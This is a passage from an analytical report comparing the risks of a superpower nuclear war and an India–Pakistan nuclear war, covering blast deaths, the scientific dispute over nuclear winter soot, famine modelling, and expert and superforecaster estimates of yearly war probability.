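Gavin prefers archives to both statistics and theory. Two scholars whose work he had criticised replied in another post on Good Authority that he underestimates what quantitative analysis can do. They also acknowledged that another article in the same journal issue had reached contrary conclusions to theirs.

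Documents don't necessarily settle such disputes either. Bailo and Goldsmith describe two specialists' explanations for why India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control during the Kargil war. Paul Kapur quoted the Indian army chief, who said the politicians wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly inferred that the main reason was fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, although he conceded that no public statement proved it. Only Ganguly's account therefore treats India's restraint as evidence for nuclear deterrence.

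The statistical studies mostly measure how the bomb affects a state or a pair of states, not whether superpowers or proliferators are more dangerous. Together, they give little support to the idea that getting the bomb generally makes a state more warlike. Horowitz's result is the best evidence for a period of heightened danger, but it concerns how states respond to challenges, not nuclear use. The differences between rivalries are much larger and better established than any average effect of the bomb. India and Pakistan have fought far more per year than the superpowers, while the superpowers have had nearly all the known false alarms. No dataset can show how often fighting or false alarms would lead to nuclear use, because neither has done so since 1945.

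## How bad a regional or a superpower nuclear war would be

A nuclear war would kill people near the explosions through blast, heat and radiation. It might also kill people on other continents if smoke from burning cities rose high enough to dim the sun and ruin harvests. Estimating the effect of the smoke means estimating, in turn, how many weapons explode and how big they are, what they hit, how much burns, how much soot the fires make, how much of it reaches the stratosphere, how far the world cools, how much food is lost and how many people starve. Researchers disagree most about how high the soot would rise.

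### Weapons and targets

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical war between the two countries day by day. Terrorists kill many members of India's government, and Indian tanks cross into Pakistan. Pakistan fires ten small nuclear weapons at them on its own soil. Both sides attack airfields and weapon depots over the next two days, and by the end of the week they are destroying each other's cities. Over the whole war, 100 weapons explode over urban areas in Pakistan, 150 over urban areas in India, and 85 on battlefields and at isolated bases.

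Nobody outside the Indian and Pakistani governments knows how powerful their weapons are. Their 1998 tests ranged from 12 to 45 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15). Toon and colleagues therefore ran the scenario three times, with yields of 15, 50 and 100 kilotons.

The scenario is close to a worst case. It assumes that India and Pakistan each have 250 warheads by 2025, that India holds back 100 to deter China, and that Pakistan uses its whole stockpile. That comes to 400 warheads fired or lost in the attempt, more than the estimated 360 they now have. A committee of the US National Academies thought a country would more plausibly use about half its stockpile. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), suggested 150 warheads for a war between regional powers and 2,000 for a large war between major ones.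 The committee also expected military planners to choose more targets outside cities than inside them.

In South Asia that distinction may not save many people, because garrisons, airfields and refineries often stand inside cities, and India's stated policy is massive retaliation. But it matters a great deal for the superpowers, which have hundreds of missile silos in thinly populated areas. The standard superpower scenario in nuclear winter research leaves out these silos and assumes that 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each explode in urban areas. Researchers usually call it a war between the United States and Russia, but it also includes attacks on China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain.

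### Deaths from the explosions

A single 15-kiloton bomb over the most crowded part of urban Pakistan could kill about 700,000 people, and a 100-kiloton bomb about 2 million. Toon and colleagues calculated this from population maps and from how death rates at Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell with distance from the explosion. For a whole war between India and Pakistan, they estimate about 50 million deaths with 15-kiloton weapons and about 125 million with 100-kiloton weapons. India would lose two to three times as many people as Pakistan, but Pakistan would lose about twice as large a share of its urban population.

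A much smaller war would still kill 10 million people, the threshold for a catastrophe in this report. Fifty 15-kiloton bombs on each country's most densely populated areas would kill about 27 million. If each bomb killed 700,000 people, reaching 10 million would take at least 15 bombs, and somewhat more because the later targets are less crowded.

For the superpower scenario, the same kind of calculation gives 360 million direct deaths, or about 80,000 per explosion. Weapons of the same size in South Asia would kill about 500,000 per explosion. The superpower average is lower because the superpowers have far more weapons than densely populated targets.

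If the United States and Russia attacked only each other's nuclear forces, far fewer people would die than if they also attacked cities. In 1979 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a Soviet attack on missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports would kill up to about 20 million Americans, most of them through fallout. Its upper estimates for an attack that also hit cities and industry were around 160 million. Arsenals have shrunk since then and the American population has grown, so these figures show only the scale of the difference. An attack on forces could still be a catastrophe, because weapons aimed at silos explode at ground level and throw up radioactive dust, and some bomber bases and most naval ports are close to large towns. But silos are surrounded by fields and pasture, so attacking them would produce much less soot than attacking cities.

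### How much would burn

Hiroshima is the main evidence for what happens after a nuclear explosion over a city. About 20 minutes after the explosion, many small fires merged into a firestorm, a single column of rising hot air that draws in wind from every side. The firestorm was fully developed two to three hours after the explosion and burned about 13 square kilometres.

Toon and colleagues assume that every 15-kiloton bomb would burn the same area and that larger bombs would burn proportionally more. They then assume 11,000 kilograms of burnable material for each person in the burned area, including that person's share of offices, shops, fuel stations and asphalt. Two per cent of what burns becomes soot, and rain inside the smoke column washes out a fifth of that. For one 15-kiloton bomb on a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre, the calculation runs as follows:

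- People in the burned area: 13 × 20,000 = 260,000
- Fuel: 260,000 × 11,000 kg = 2.9 million metric tons, or 22 grams per square centimetre
- Soot: 2 per cent of the fuel, or 57,000 tons
- Soot left after rain: 80 per cent, or 46,000 tons

A hundred such fires would send 4.6 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere, close to the 5 Tg that earlier studies used for a war with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. With 250 urban explosions, the total would be 16 Tg for 15-kiloton weapons, 27 Tg for 50-kiloton weapons and nearly 37 Tg for 100-kiloton weapons.

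The fuel estimate is open to doubt. It assumes 11 tons of fuel per person, a figure that comes mainly from 1980s studies of rich countries. At that rate, a family of six living in two rooms in Karachi would have 66 tons. The densest Indian and Pakistani districts, with up to 80,000 people per square kilometre, would have 88 grams per square centimetre, whereas estimates for the centres of American cities ranged from 23 to 63. Toon and his co-authors earlier suggested that poorer countries might have half as much fuel per person. They now think that rural areas distorted that figure, and they cite a finding that Indian offices contain about as much fuel as British ones. But most people in these districts live in homes that are nothing like offices. The calculation also assumes that all the fuel in a firestorm burns, although Toon and his co-authors say that rubble might bury a fifth or more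 of it.

### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years. Toon's group places the soot about 9 to 13.5 kilometres up and does not assume that fires push it directly into the stratosphere. Sunlight heats the black particles, which warm the surrounding air, and the rising air carries the soot higher. In their model, 65 to 70 per cent of the soot is not removed by rain.

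Scientists observed this self-lofting after forest fires in British Columbia in August 2017, when the smoke cloud climbed from 12 to more than 23 kilometres in about two months. But the cloud contained only 0.006 Tg of soot, and the observation does not show that burning cities would lift their soot high enough for the process to start.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire instead of assuming how high its smoke would rise. They used the older scenario in which each side explodes fifty 15-kiloton weapons. When they placed 5 Tg of soot directly in the upper troposphere, their climate model produced about the same cooling as earlier studies. When they used the soot from their simulated fires, the cooling was much weaker and there was no nuclear winter. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg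 of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres. Their published figures imply that only about 6 per cent reached the stratosphere.

| Step, for 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | Toon's method | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 22 g/cm² in the example above | about 1 g/cm² |
| Soot produced | about 6 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 65–70% | about 6% |
| Climate if 5 Tg starts at 9–13 km | strong cooling | similar cooling |

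The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the fire. Their soot totals are close only by coincidence. The Los Alamos team assumed much less fuel than Toon's group but, as a deliberate upper limit, assumed that all the fuel that burned became soot, while Toon's group assumed that 2 per cent did. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the Los Alamos work with an earlier study from Toon's side, also attributes their opposite conclusions to how they treated the soot source and the kind of fire.

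Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues published four objections, which the Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. Each objection should be judged separately.

The objection about fuel is the strongest. The Los Alamos team had simulated an attack on a suburb about 8 kilometres from the centre of Atlanta. According to Glasstone and Dolan's standard handbook on nuclear weapons effects, a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and the suburb had about 1. Toon and colleagues say that even the least crowded of their Pakistani targets had about ten times as much. This is true for 15-kiloton weapons, but 100-kiloton weapons take in more of the surrounding suburbs, and the population around the last Pakistani target falls as low as 1,600 per square kilometre. Toon and colleagues' own rule for estimating fuel from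 population gives less than 2 grams there, so the Atlanta suburb reasonably represents some targets, though not central Delhi.

The Los Alamos team agreed that no firestorm had formed in its simulation and ran more with heavier fuel loads. Even with 73 grams of fuel per square centimetre, more than any estimate for American city centres, only about 6 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere. The team also argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most of the buildings are concrete. This is a better argument than the Atlanta simulation, since Hiroshima, where a firestorm did form, was largely built of wood.

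The simulated wind blew at 2.4 metres per second, and a firestorm can form in winds of up to 3.6, so Robock's complaint that the wind was too strong is weak. The third objection was that the simulation left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. That heat helps to lift smoke, and the Los Alamos team accepted that this needed more research.

The fourth objection was that the simulation covered only about 40 minutes. The team replied that fires release most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere early on. At Hiroshima, though, the firestorm was only beginning 20 minutes after the explosion and took two hours or more to develop fully. If modern fires grew at that pace, the simulation would have ended before the strongest updraughts.

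Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American nuclear weapons laboratory, then varied the conditions in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). With 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, the soot soon cleared from the lower atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. With 16 grams, and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface, by a global average of 1 to 1.5°C according to ZME Science. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

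The Livermore results make both extreme positions less likely, because a war fought over dense city centres could cool the world but one fought mainly over bases and suburbs probably would not. The results also count against the suspicion that weapons laboratories play down nuclear winter, since two of them reached different answers. It is still unclear whether a modern concrete city would burn like Hiroshima, and no experiment can reproduce such a fire at full scale.

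### How far the world would cool

Toon and colleagues estimate that 16 to 37 Tg of soot would lower average global temperatures by 2 to 5°C and rainfall by 15 to 30 per cent. Temperatures would be lowest about three years after the war and take more than a decade to recover. With 27 Tg, much of North America and Europe would be over 10°C colder. At the height of the last ice age, the world was about 3 to 8°C colder than in pre-industrial times, although that cold lasted for thousands of years.

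If a superpower war put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, farmland would cool by almost 15°C at the worst point, and mid-latitude grain regions could stay below freezing for several years.

Most of these results come from a single family of American climate models. In December 2025, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues published the first such simulations with a Canadian model in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*. They placed 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia at about the height that Toon's group uses. More than two-thirds of it disappeared within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, the world was only 0.2 to 0.6°C colder than normal. In the mildest case, the first summer was warmer than normal because the soot that stayed low trapped heat.

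The Canadian model may not be the better one, because it represents the stratosphere coarsely and starts the war in January, when there is less northern sunlight to lift the soot. But its results show that how soot would affect the climate is less settled than the agreement between Los Alamos and its critics suggested. In this model, doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg put 2.6 times as much into the stratosphere, because denser smoke heats up more and rises more easily. If that is right, large wars would be worse than their size alone suggests, and small ones would be milder.

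Soot in the stratosphere would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Research presented by Zhihong Zhuo, and described by Le Page (2026) in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, suggests that a small war between those countries could destroy as much ozone as a larger one between the United States and Russia. This is because smoke from the tropics does more damage, according to the research. The direct effect on human health looks small. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after a 5 Tg war. They expect slightly fewer skin cancer deaths than normal after a 150 Tg war, because thick soot would block the ultraviolet light at first. Nobody has yet worked out how the extra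 ultraviolet light would affect crops.

### Harvests and famine

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers and including Toon combined these soot figures with models of crops, fisheries and livestock. Their study is the source of the widely quoted claims that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after a superpower war.

| War | Explosions on urban targets | Direct deaths | Soot | People without food in the second year |
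|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 5 Tg | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 16 Tg | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 27 Tg | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 37 Tg | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 47 Tg | 2.5 billion |
| Superpowers and other major states | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 150 Tg | 5.3 billion |

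The largest South Asian case involves 500 explosions, more than today's arsenals could produce. The 2.1 billion figure in the row above it depends on every urban weapon having a yield of 100 kilotons, more than twice the yield of any weapon either country is known to have tested. The 16 Tg row uses yields that both countries have demonstrated, but it still requires more than two-thirds of all their warheads to explode over urban areas.

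Crops would suffer first in the north, where growing seasons are already short. Worldwide, harvested calories would fall by 7 per cent with 5 Tg of soot, up to 50 per cent with 47 Tg and around 90 per cent with 150 Tg. Fisheries would suffer less, but they supply too little food to make up the difference. With 27 Tg, the food available would fall by about 80 per cent in Russia and 60 per cent in China but rise slightly in India. The Indian figure is hard to believe because the crop model assumes that farmers never run short of irrigation water, while in Toon's climate simulation rain almost stops over India.

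The number of people who starve depends on what governments do as well as on the weather. The modellers assumed that all international trade in food stops, that people eat up their stores in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives the minimum diet of 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can feed, and nothing to the rest. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that farmers do not switch to hardier crops and nobody develops new kinds of food, or too low because it leaves out killing frosts and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

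The assumption about trade matters most in the smaller wars. By the same method, ending the food trade in 2010, with no war, would have left about 5 per cent of people, some 350 million, without food. That is more than in the 5 Tg case, where the diverted animal feed makes up for the lost crops. So the famine in the 5 Tg case comes from the loss of trade, and soot adds little to it. If countries shared all their food equally, there would be enough for everyone at 5 Tg, and also at 16 Tg if households halved their waste. At 47 Tg, everyone could survive only if people also wasted nothing and ate all the crops now fed to animals.

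After a superpower war that produced 150 Tg of soot, sharing food could not prevent mass starvation. The average food supply would fall by about 77 per cent, from 2,855 kilocalories per person a day to around 650, roughly a third of the minimum diet. Only foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein grown from gas, could add much to that, and no country could now produce nearly enough of them.

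Equal sharing is also unrealistic, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food. After a South Asian war, the death toll abroad would probably fall between the few deaths expected under perfect cooperation and the billion or more the model estimates if borders close. Trade could fail even without much cooling. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that a limited nuclear exchange could drive up food prices and bring down water and power systems far from the fighting.

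### What the National Academies concluded

At Congress's request, the National Academies published an independent review of this research in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how many people any war would kill. It judged that scientists understand the climate system itself fairly well, but understand least well what would come before the climate effects (the choice of weapons and targets, the fires and their smoke) and after them (the responses of ecosystems and societies).

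The committee found that nobody has good data on how much flammable material modern cities contain, that rubble may burn quite differently from standing buildings, and that the fires of the Second World War may be poor guides. Models of how smoke rises are adequate, but the fire models that provide their heat inputs often are not. Another major uncertainty is how much soot rain would remove. Errors at each step carry into the next, so "reasonable assumptions" about how smoke behaves can give vastly different results for the same war.

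The National Academies committee associates global climate effects with large exchanges between major powers, and regional environmental damage with smaller conflicts. But elsewhere it says that even a regional war would cause substantial drops in temperature and sunlight. Both could be true, depending on how many dense cities burned. The committee's main recommendation was that different groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

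Toon accepts part of this criticism. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture he gave at Stanford in October 2026, describes deaths from blast and burns as relatively easy to calculate and deaths from environmental change as difficult to predict, but adds that environmental change could kill ten times as many people.

The United Nations is also studying the question, for the first time since 1988. In December 2024 its General Assembly set up a 21-member scientific panel to examine the effects of nuclear war on climate, health and farming. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists the panel's report for 2027. UNA-UK, a British campaigning group, notes that 144 countries, including China, voted for the panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The panel can help by choosing scenarios that all sides accept, but it will face the same shortage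 of evidence about burning cities.

### What the dispute means for the comparison

Superpowers could do more harm than proliferators, but how much more is very uncertain and depends mostly on the soot. The next table combines direct deaths and famine deaths from the scenarios with 250 and 4,400 urban explosions. It counts everyone left without food as dead and does not correct for some double counting.

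| Assumption | India and Pakistan | Superpowers | Superpower war worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No famine in either case | 52–127 million | 360 million | 3–7 |
| Full famine in both cases | 1–2.2 billion | 5.7 billion | 3–6 |
| Famine only after a superpower war | 52–127 million | 5.7 billion | 45–110 |

If soot rises easily, or hardly at all, a superpower war is only a few times deadlier than a full war between India and Pakistan. The gap is much larger only in the intermediate case, where a superpower war lofts enough soot to make harvests fail worldwide and a regional war does not.

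The third case is plausible. Toon's group has estimated that the 4,400 superpower explosions could produce 180 Tg of soot. If only 6 per cent of it reached the stratosphere, as in the Los Alamos simulations, that would be about 11 Tg, not much less than in the 16 Tg scenario for South Asia. At the same rate, the 250 South Asian explosions would send up between 1 and 3 Tg, which would probably do little harm to harvests. Even on the sceptics' figures, a superpower war fought against cities could cause hunger worldwide. This assumes that the same share of soot would rise from every fire, which nobody has tested for wars of that size.

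The superpower figures are also easier to reduce. The National Academies' large-war scenario uses 2,000 warheads, many of which would fall outside cities. If half of them hit urban areas and each produced as much soot as the average in the standard scenario, the total would be about 34 Tg, close to the 37 Tg from the most powerful South Asian case that today's arsenals allow. Cheung and colleagues note that estimates of soot from a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc once ranged from 20 to 290 Tg. A superpower war that mostly spared cities might therefore damage the climate no more than a war between India and Pakistan in which cities were heavily hit.

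None of this changes two conclusions. A full war between India and Pakistan would be a catastrophe several times over even if no soot reached the stratosphere, and most of the dead would be Indians and Pakistanis. Only a war involving the superpowers could produce 150 Tg of soot, enough that sharing ordinary food could not keep most people alive. The harm that a South Asian war would do to the rest of the world could range from a severe shock to trade to a famine that killed a billion people or more, which makes any ranking of rivals by expected harm uncertain too.

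## Estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war and how they divide it among rivals

The risk from nuclear war depends on its probability as well as its death toll. Researchers have estimated that probability from the record since 1945, from the rate of false alarms and crises, and from the judgement of experts and experienced forecasters. Their estimates cover periods from under three years to almost a century, so comparing them requires converting them to yearly rates. If the chance over *n* years is *P* and the risk stays steady, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). For example, a 5 per cent chance over 21 years is about 0.24 per cent a year.

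### The record since 1945

Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) begins with the simplest method, dividing one nuclear war by the 74 years since 1945. This suggests a chance of about 1.4 per cent a year, and the same calculation in 2026 gives 1.2 per cent. Rodriguez gave this estimate little weight because nobody could retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1945. If that war is excluded, the record is consistent with any yearly chance up to about 3.6 per cent.

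### Models built on false alarms and crises

False alarms are much more common than nuclear wars, so some researchers count the alarms and multiply by the chance that one would lead to war. Here is a version with invented figures:

- Serious false alarms: one every five years, or 0.2 a year
- Chance that an alarm comes during a crisis: 1 in 10
- Chance that other sensors do not expose it in time: 1 in 10
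- Chance that a leader then launches: 1 in 4
- Result: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent a year

Records can show how many alarms there have been, but nobody has observed a leader launching because of one. If each of the three probabilities could be three times higher or lower, the resulting estimate could be anywhere from 0.002 to 1.35 per cent.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used this approach in 2013 to estimate the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Rodriguez reports their median as 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The record rules out only the top of that range, because at 7 per cent a year the chance of getting through 65 years without such a war would be below 1 per cent. At 0.9 per cent a year, it would be about 56 per cent.

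Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, had made a similar calculation in 2008 for crises like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, one of which did. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, and used the same range for the chance that nuclear use would grow into full-scale war. This puts the probability of full-scale war from such crises at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year.

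Each model covers one route to war between the superpowers, so neither is enough to tell whether the superpowers are more dangerous than India and Pakistan. A similar model for South Asia would have to start from border crises, because neither government publishes records of its false alarms.

### Why survivors may underestimate the risk

If a superpower war would have killed everyone, every living historian would see a past without one, whether the yearly chance had been 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. The strength of this observer selection effect depends on how many people a war would kill.

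Decades of peace are somewhat weaker evidence against a superpower war than against a regional one, because a deadlier war leaves fewer people alive to observe that it happened. Suppose there had been a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war since 1945. If the war killed 2 per cent of humanity, about half of the people alive today across all possible histories would live in one that had avoided it, so the peaceful record would be only slightly misleading. If it killed 70 per cent, roughly the toll in the worst superpower scenario, 77 per cent of them would.

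Philosophers dispute whether to correct for this at all, since any given person is also more likely to be alive if the risk was low. Even those who accept the correction should make it small for a war that most people would survive.

### What goes into an average

Rodriguez combined several kinds of evidence and arrived at about 1.1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. Both match simple averages of the figures she cites:

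- Any nuclear war: 1.4 (the record), 2.2 (a 2005 survey), 0.39 (a 2008 survey) and 0.40 (forecasters in 2018)
- United States and Russia: 0.9 (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler), 0.24 (a 2015 poll) and 0.01 (forecasters in 2018)

Most of the American-Russian figure comes from the false-alarm model, and without it the average falls to about 0.13 per cent. The lowest number comes from forecasters who estimated a 1 per cent chance that some state would kill at least one person with a nuclear weapon before 2021 and, if one did, a 3 per cent chance that the attack would kill anyone in Russia.

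The two averages, 0.38 and 1.1, use different sources and count attacks of very different sizes, so their ratio of about a third is a poor estimate of the superpowers' share of the risk. Rodriguez calls her figures "deceptively precise".

### The survey of 2024

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists so far, covering 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The researchers asked them for the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years, including deaths from famine in that time.

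The median expert estimate was 5 per cent and the median superforecaster estimate was 1 per cent, equivalent to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. The median among 401 members of the American public was 10 per cent. Experts disagreed more among themselves than with the superforecasters. The middle half of expert estimates ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, compared with 0.15 to 2.3 per cent for superforecasters.

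The next table sets these answers beside earlier ones collected by Williams and colleagues and Rodriguez.

| Who answered | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| Experts, 2008 | A nuclear war that kills at least 1 million by 2100 | 0.39% |
| The same experts, 2008 | A nuclear war that kills at least 1 billion by 2100 | 0.12% |
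| 50 security experts, 2015 | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 0.45% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | A state's nuclear attack that kills anyone before 2021 | 0.40% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million by 2045 | 0.24% |
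| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 0.05% |

The 2022 answers come from a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the chances of several kinds of global disaster, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The 2022 superforecasters gave a war that kills a tenth of humanity a slightly higher yearly chance than the 2024 superforecasters gave a war that kills at least 10 million, even though the deadlier war must be less likely. This inconsistency is a reason not to read much into differences of a few hundredths of a per cent.

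The 2024 experts' answers about events that could lead to catastrophe also imply a lower risk than their direct estimate. The median expert saw a 1 per cent chance of deliberate nuclear use before 2030 and a 1.3 per cent chance of inadvertent use. Deliberate use would raise that expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 20 per cent, and inadvertent use would raise it to 15 per cent.

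- 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.013 × 0.15 = 0.4 per cent before 2030, or about 0.07 per cent a year

This is less than a third of 0.24 per cent. The superforecasters' figure also falls, from 0.05 to below 0.01 per cent a year. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying medians removes the influence of the few people who gave high answers at every step, and some experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030. But the gap could also arise because people overestimate the probability of a frightening event when they judge it as a whole.

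### How the experts divided the risk

Williams and colleagues also asked which rivalry would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. Participants divided 100 per cent among five rival pairs and "other". On average they gave Russia and NATO the largest share, but the shares were fairly even.

Each expert chose one pair of rivals to answer detailed questions about. For each pair, the next table separates the experts who chose it from those who did not. The last column shows the two shares multiplied by the experts' estimate of 0.24 per cent a year.

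| Rival pair | Median share, experts who chose it | Median share, other experts | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% | 0.05–0.06% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% | 0.05–0.07% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% | about 0.04% |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% | 0.02–0.04% |

The fifth pair, Israel and Iran, is missing because experts were not given it as an option. The medians need not add up to 100. If superforecasters divided the risk the same way, each yearly figure would be about a fifth as large.

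Russia and NATO account for only a fifth to a quarter of the risk, so these shares do not support the view that a catastrophe would almost certainly come from the superpowers. But the United States would probably also fight in a nuclear war over Korea or against China, so three of the four pairs in the table involve at least one superpower.

The mix of specialists does not seem to have distorted the ranking much. About half the experts chose Russia and NATO as their specialty, but they gave that pair only a slightly larger share of the risk than the other experts did. The Korea specialists were the only group whose answers differed significantly from everyone else's.

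The even spread is harder to trust, because people who divide 100 per cent among a list of options tend towards equal shares, which for six options is about 17 per cent each. If the list had split Russia's rivalry with NATO into separate wars over Ukraine, the Baltic states and the Arctic, the total for Russia would probably have been higher. It seems safe to conclude that these experts saw no single dominant danger, but not that Korea is as dangerous as Russia.

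*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) used a different method and produced no ranking. It describes three workshops held in 2024, in which a total of 36 participants considered American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths in 2029. Participants estimated the chance of each further step: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and an attack on an American state. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton had hoped to learn which rival was the most dangerous, but the estimates varied so widely that no comparison came close to statistical significance. For one Chinese crisis, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of an attack on an American state differed by 20 orders of magnitude.

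### Wars and weapons that would raise the risk

In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues also asked experts how likely certain events were before 2030, and how the risk of a catastrophe by 2045 would change if they happened. "War" in the table means more than 500 deaths in fighting within one calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Experts' median chance | Risk of catastrophe multiplied by | Fall in risk if the event were ruled out |
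|---|---|---|---|
| War between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 11% |
| War between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3.0 | 22% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 43% |
| War between China and the United States | 10% | 1.8 | 9% |
| War between North Korea and the United States | 4% | 1.7 | 3% |
| War between North and South Korea | 8% | 1.6 | 5% |
| War between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 10% |
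| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Another new state acquires them | 1% | 1.3 | below 1% |
| A terrorist or other non-state group acquires them | 1% | 2.0 | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If an event has probability *p* and multiplies the risk by *r*, learning that it will not happen lowers the risk by *p*(*r* − 1)/(1 − *p*). For an Iranian bomb, that is 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75, or 17 per cent. The rows can't be added together because they overlap. For example, an invasion of Taiwan could become a war between China and the United States.

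Fighting between Russia and NATO would raise the experts' estimate of the risk most, but a Chinese invasion of Taiwan contributes more to the total because they thought it much more likely. An Iranian bomb would raise their estimate by only half, but it contributes more than a direct Russian-American war because they also thought it more likely. Proliferation therefore adds to the experts' concern mainly through Iran.

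The superforecasters agreed with the experts that a Russian-American war would multiply the risk by 2.8, but gave such a war only a 1.8 per cent chance. They put Iran's chance of getting the bomb at 30 per cent, slightly higher than the experts did, but thought it would increase the risk less, multiplying it by 1.2. The median superforecaster would not change the forecast after a war between India and Pakistan. This is understandable, since the two fought at Kargil without using nuclear weapons, but another war might escalate further.

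These answers describe what an event would reveal as well as what it would cause. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, might convince people that deterrence was failing everywhere. Even so, the Taiwan answer is hard to reconcile with the previous table, in which experts named China and the United States as the main cause of only 10 to 15 per cent of nuclear catastrophes. A 25 per cent chance of an invasion multiplied by 2.3 implies that 57 per cent of catastrophes would follow one. Only 36 experts supplied the multiplier for Taiwan, so the figure of 43 per cent is very rough.

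The median participant would not change the forecast after a North Korean nuclear test, an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a terrorist attack in India blamed on Pakistan, or an accidental nuclear explosion. About 15 per cent of participants thought an accidental explosion would lower the risk by frightening governments into taking more care. Such an accident nearly happened in 1961, when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of the two bombs it carried went through three of its four arming steps. Rodriguez notes that an explosion could have killed millions, though that does not show it would have started a war.

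### Which states might use a single weapon

A single small bomb might kill from zero to several hundred thousand people, whereas killing 10 million would normally take many bombs on crowded cities. New nuclear states with small arsenals should therefore feature more in answers about any nuclear use than in answers about catastrophe, but the surveys don't clearly show this.

The Atlantic Council, a research group in Washington, asks geopolitical analysts each year what they expect over the next decade. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports 447 people's answers from November and December 2025. Only 22 per cent expected any state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon. Respondents could name more than one possible user.

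| Possible user | Named in late 2024 | Named in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26% | 15% |
| North Korea | 24% | 10% |
| United States | 5% | 8% |
| Terrorist groups | 19% | 8% |
| Israel | 12% | 5% |

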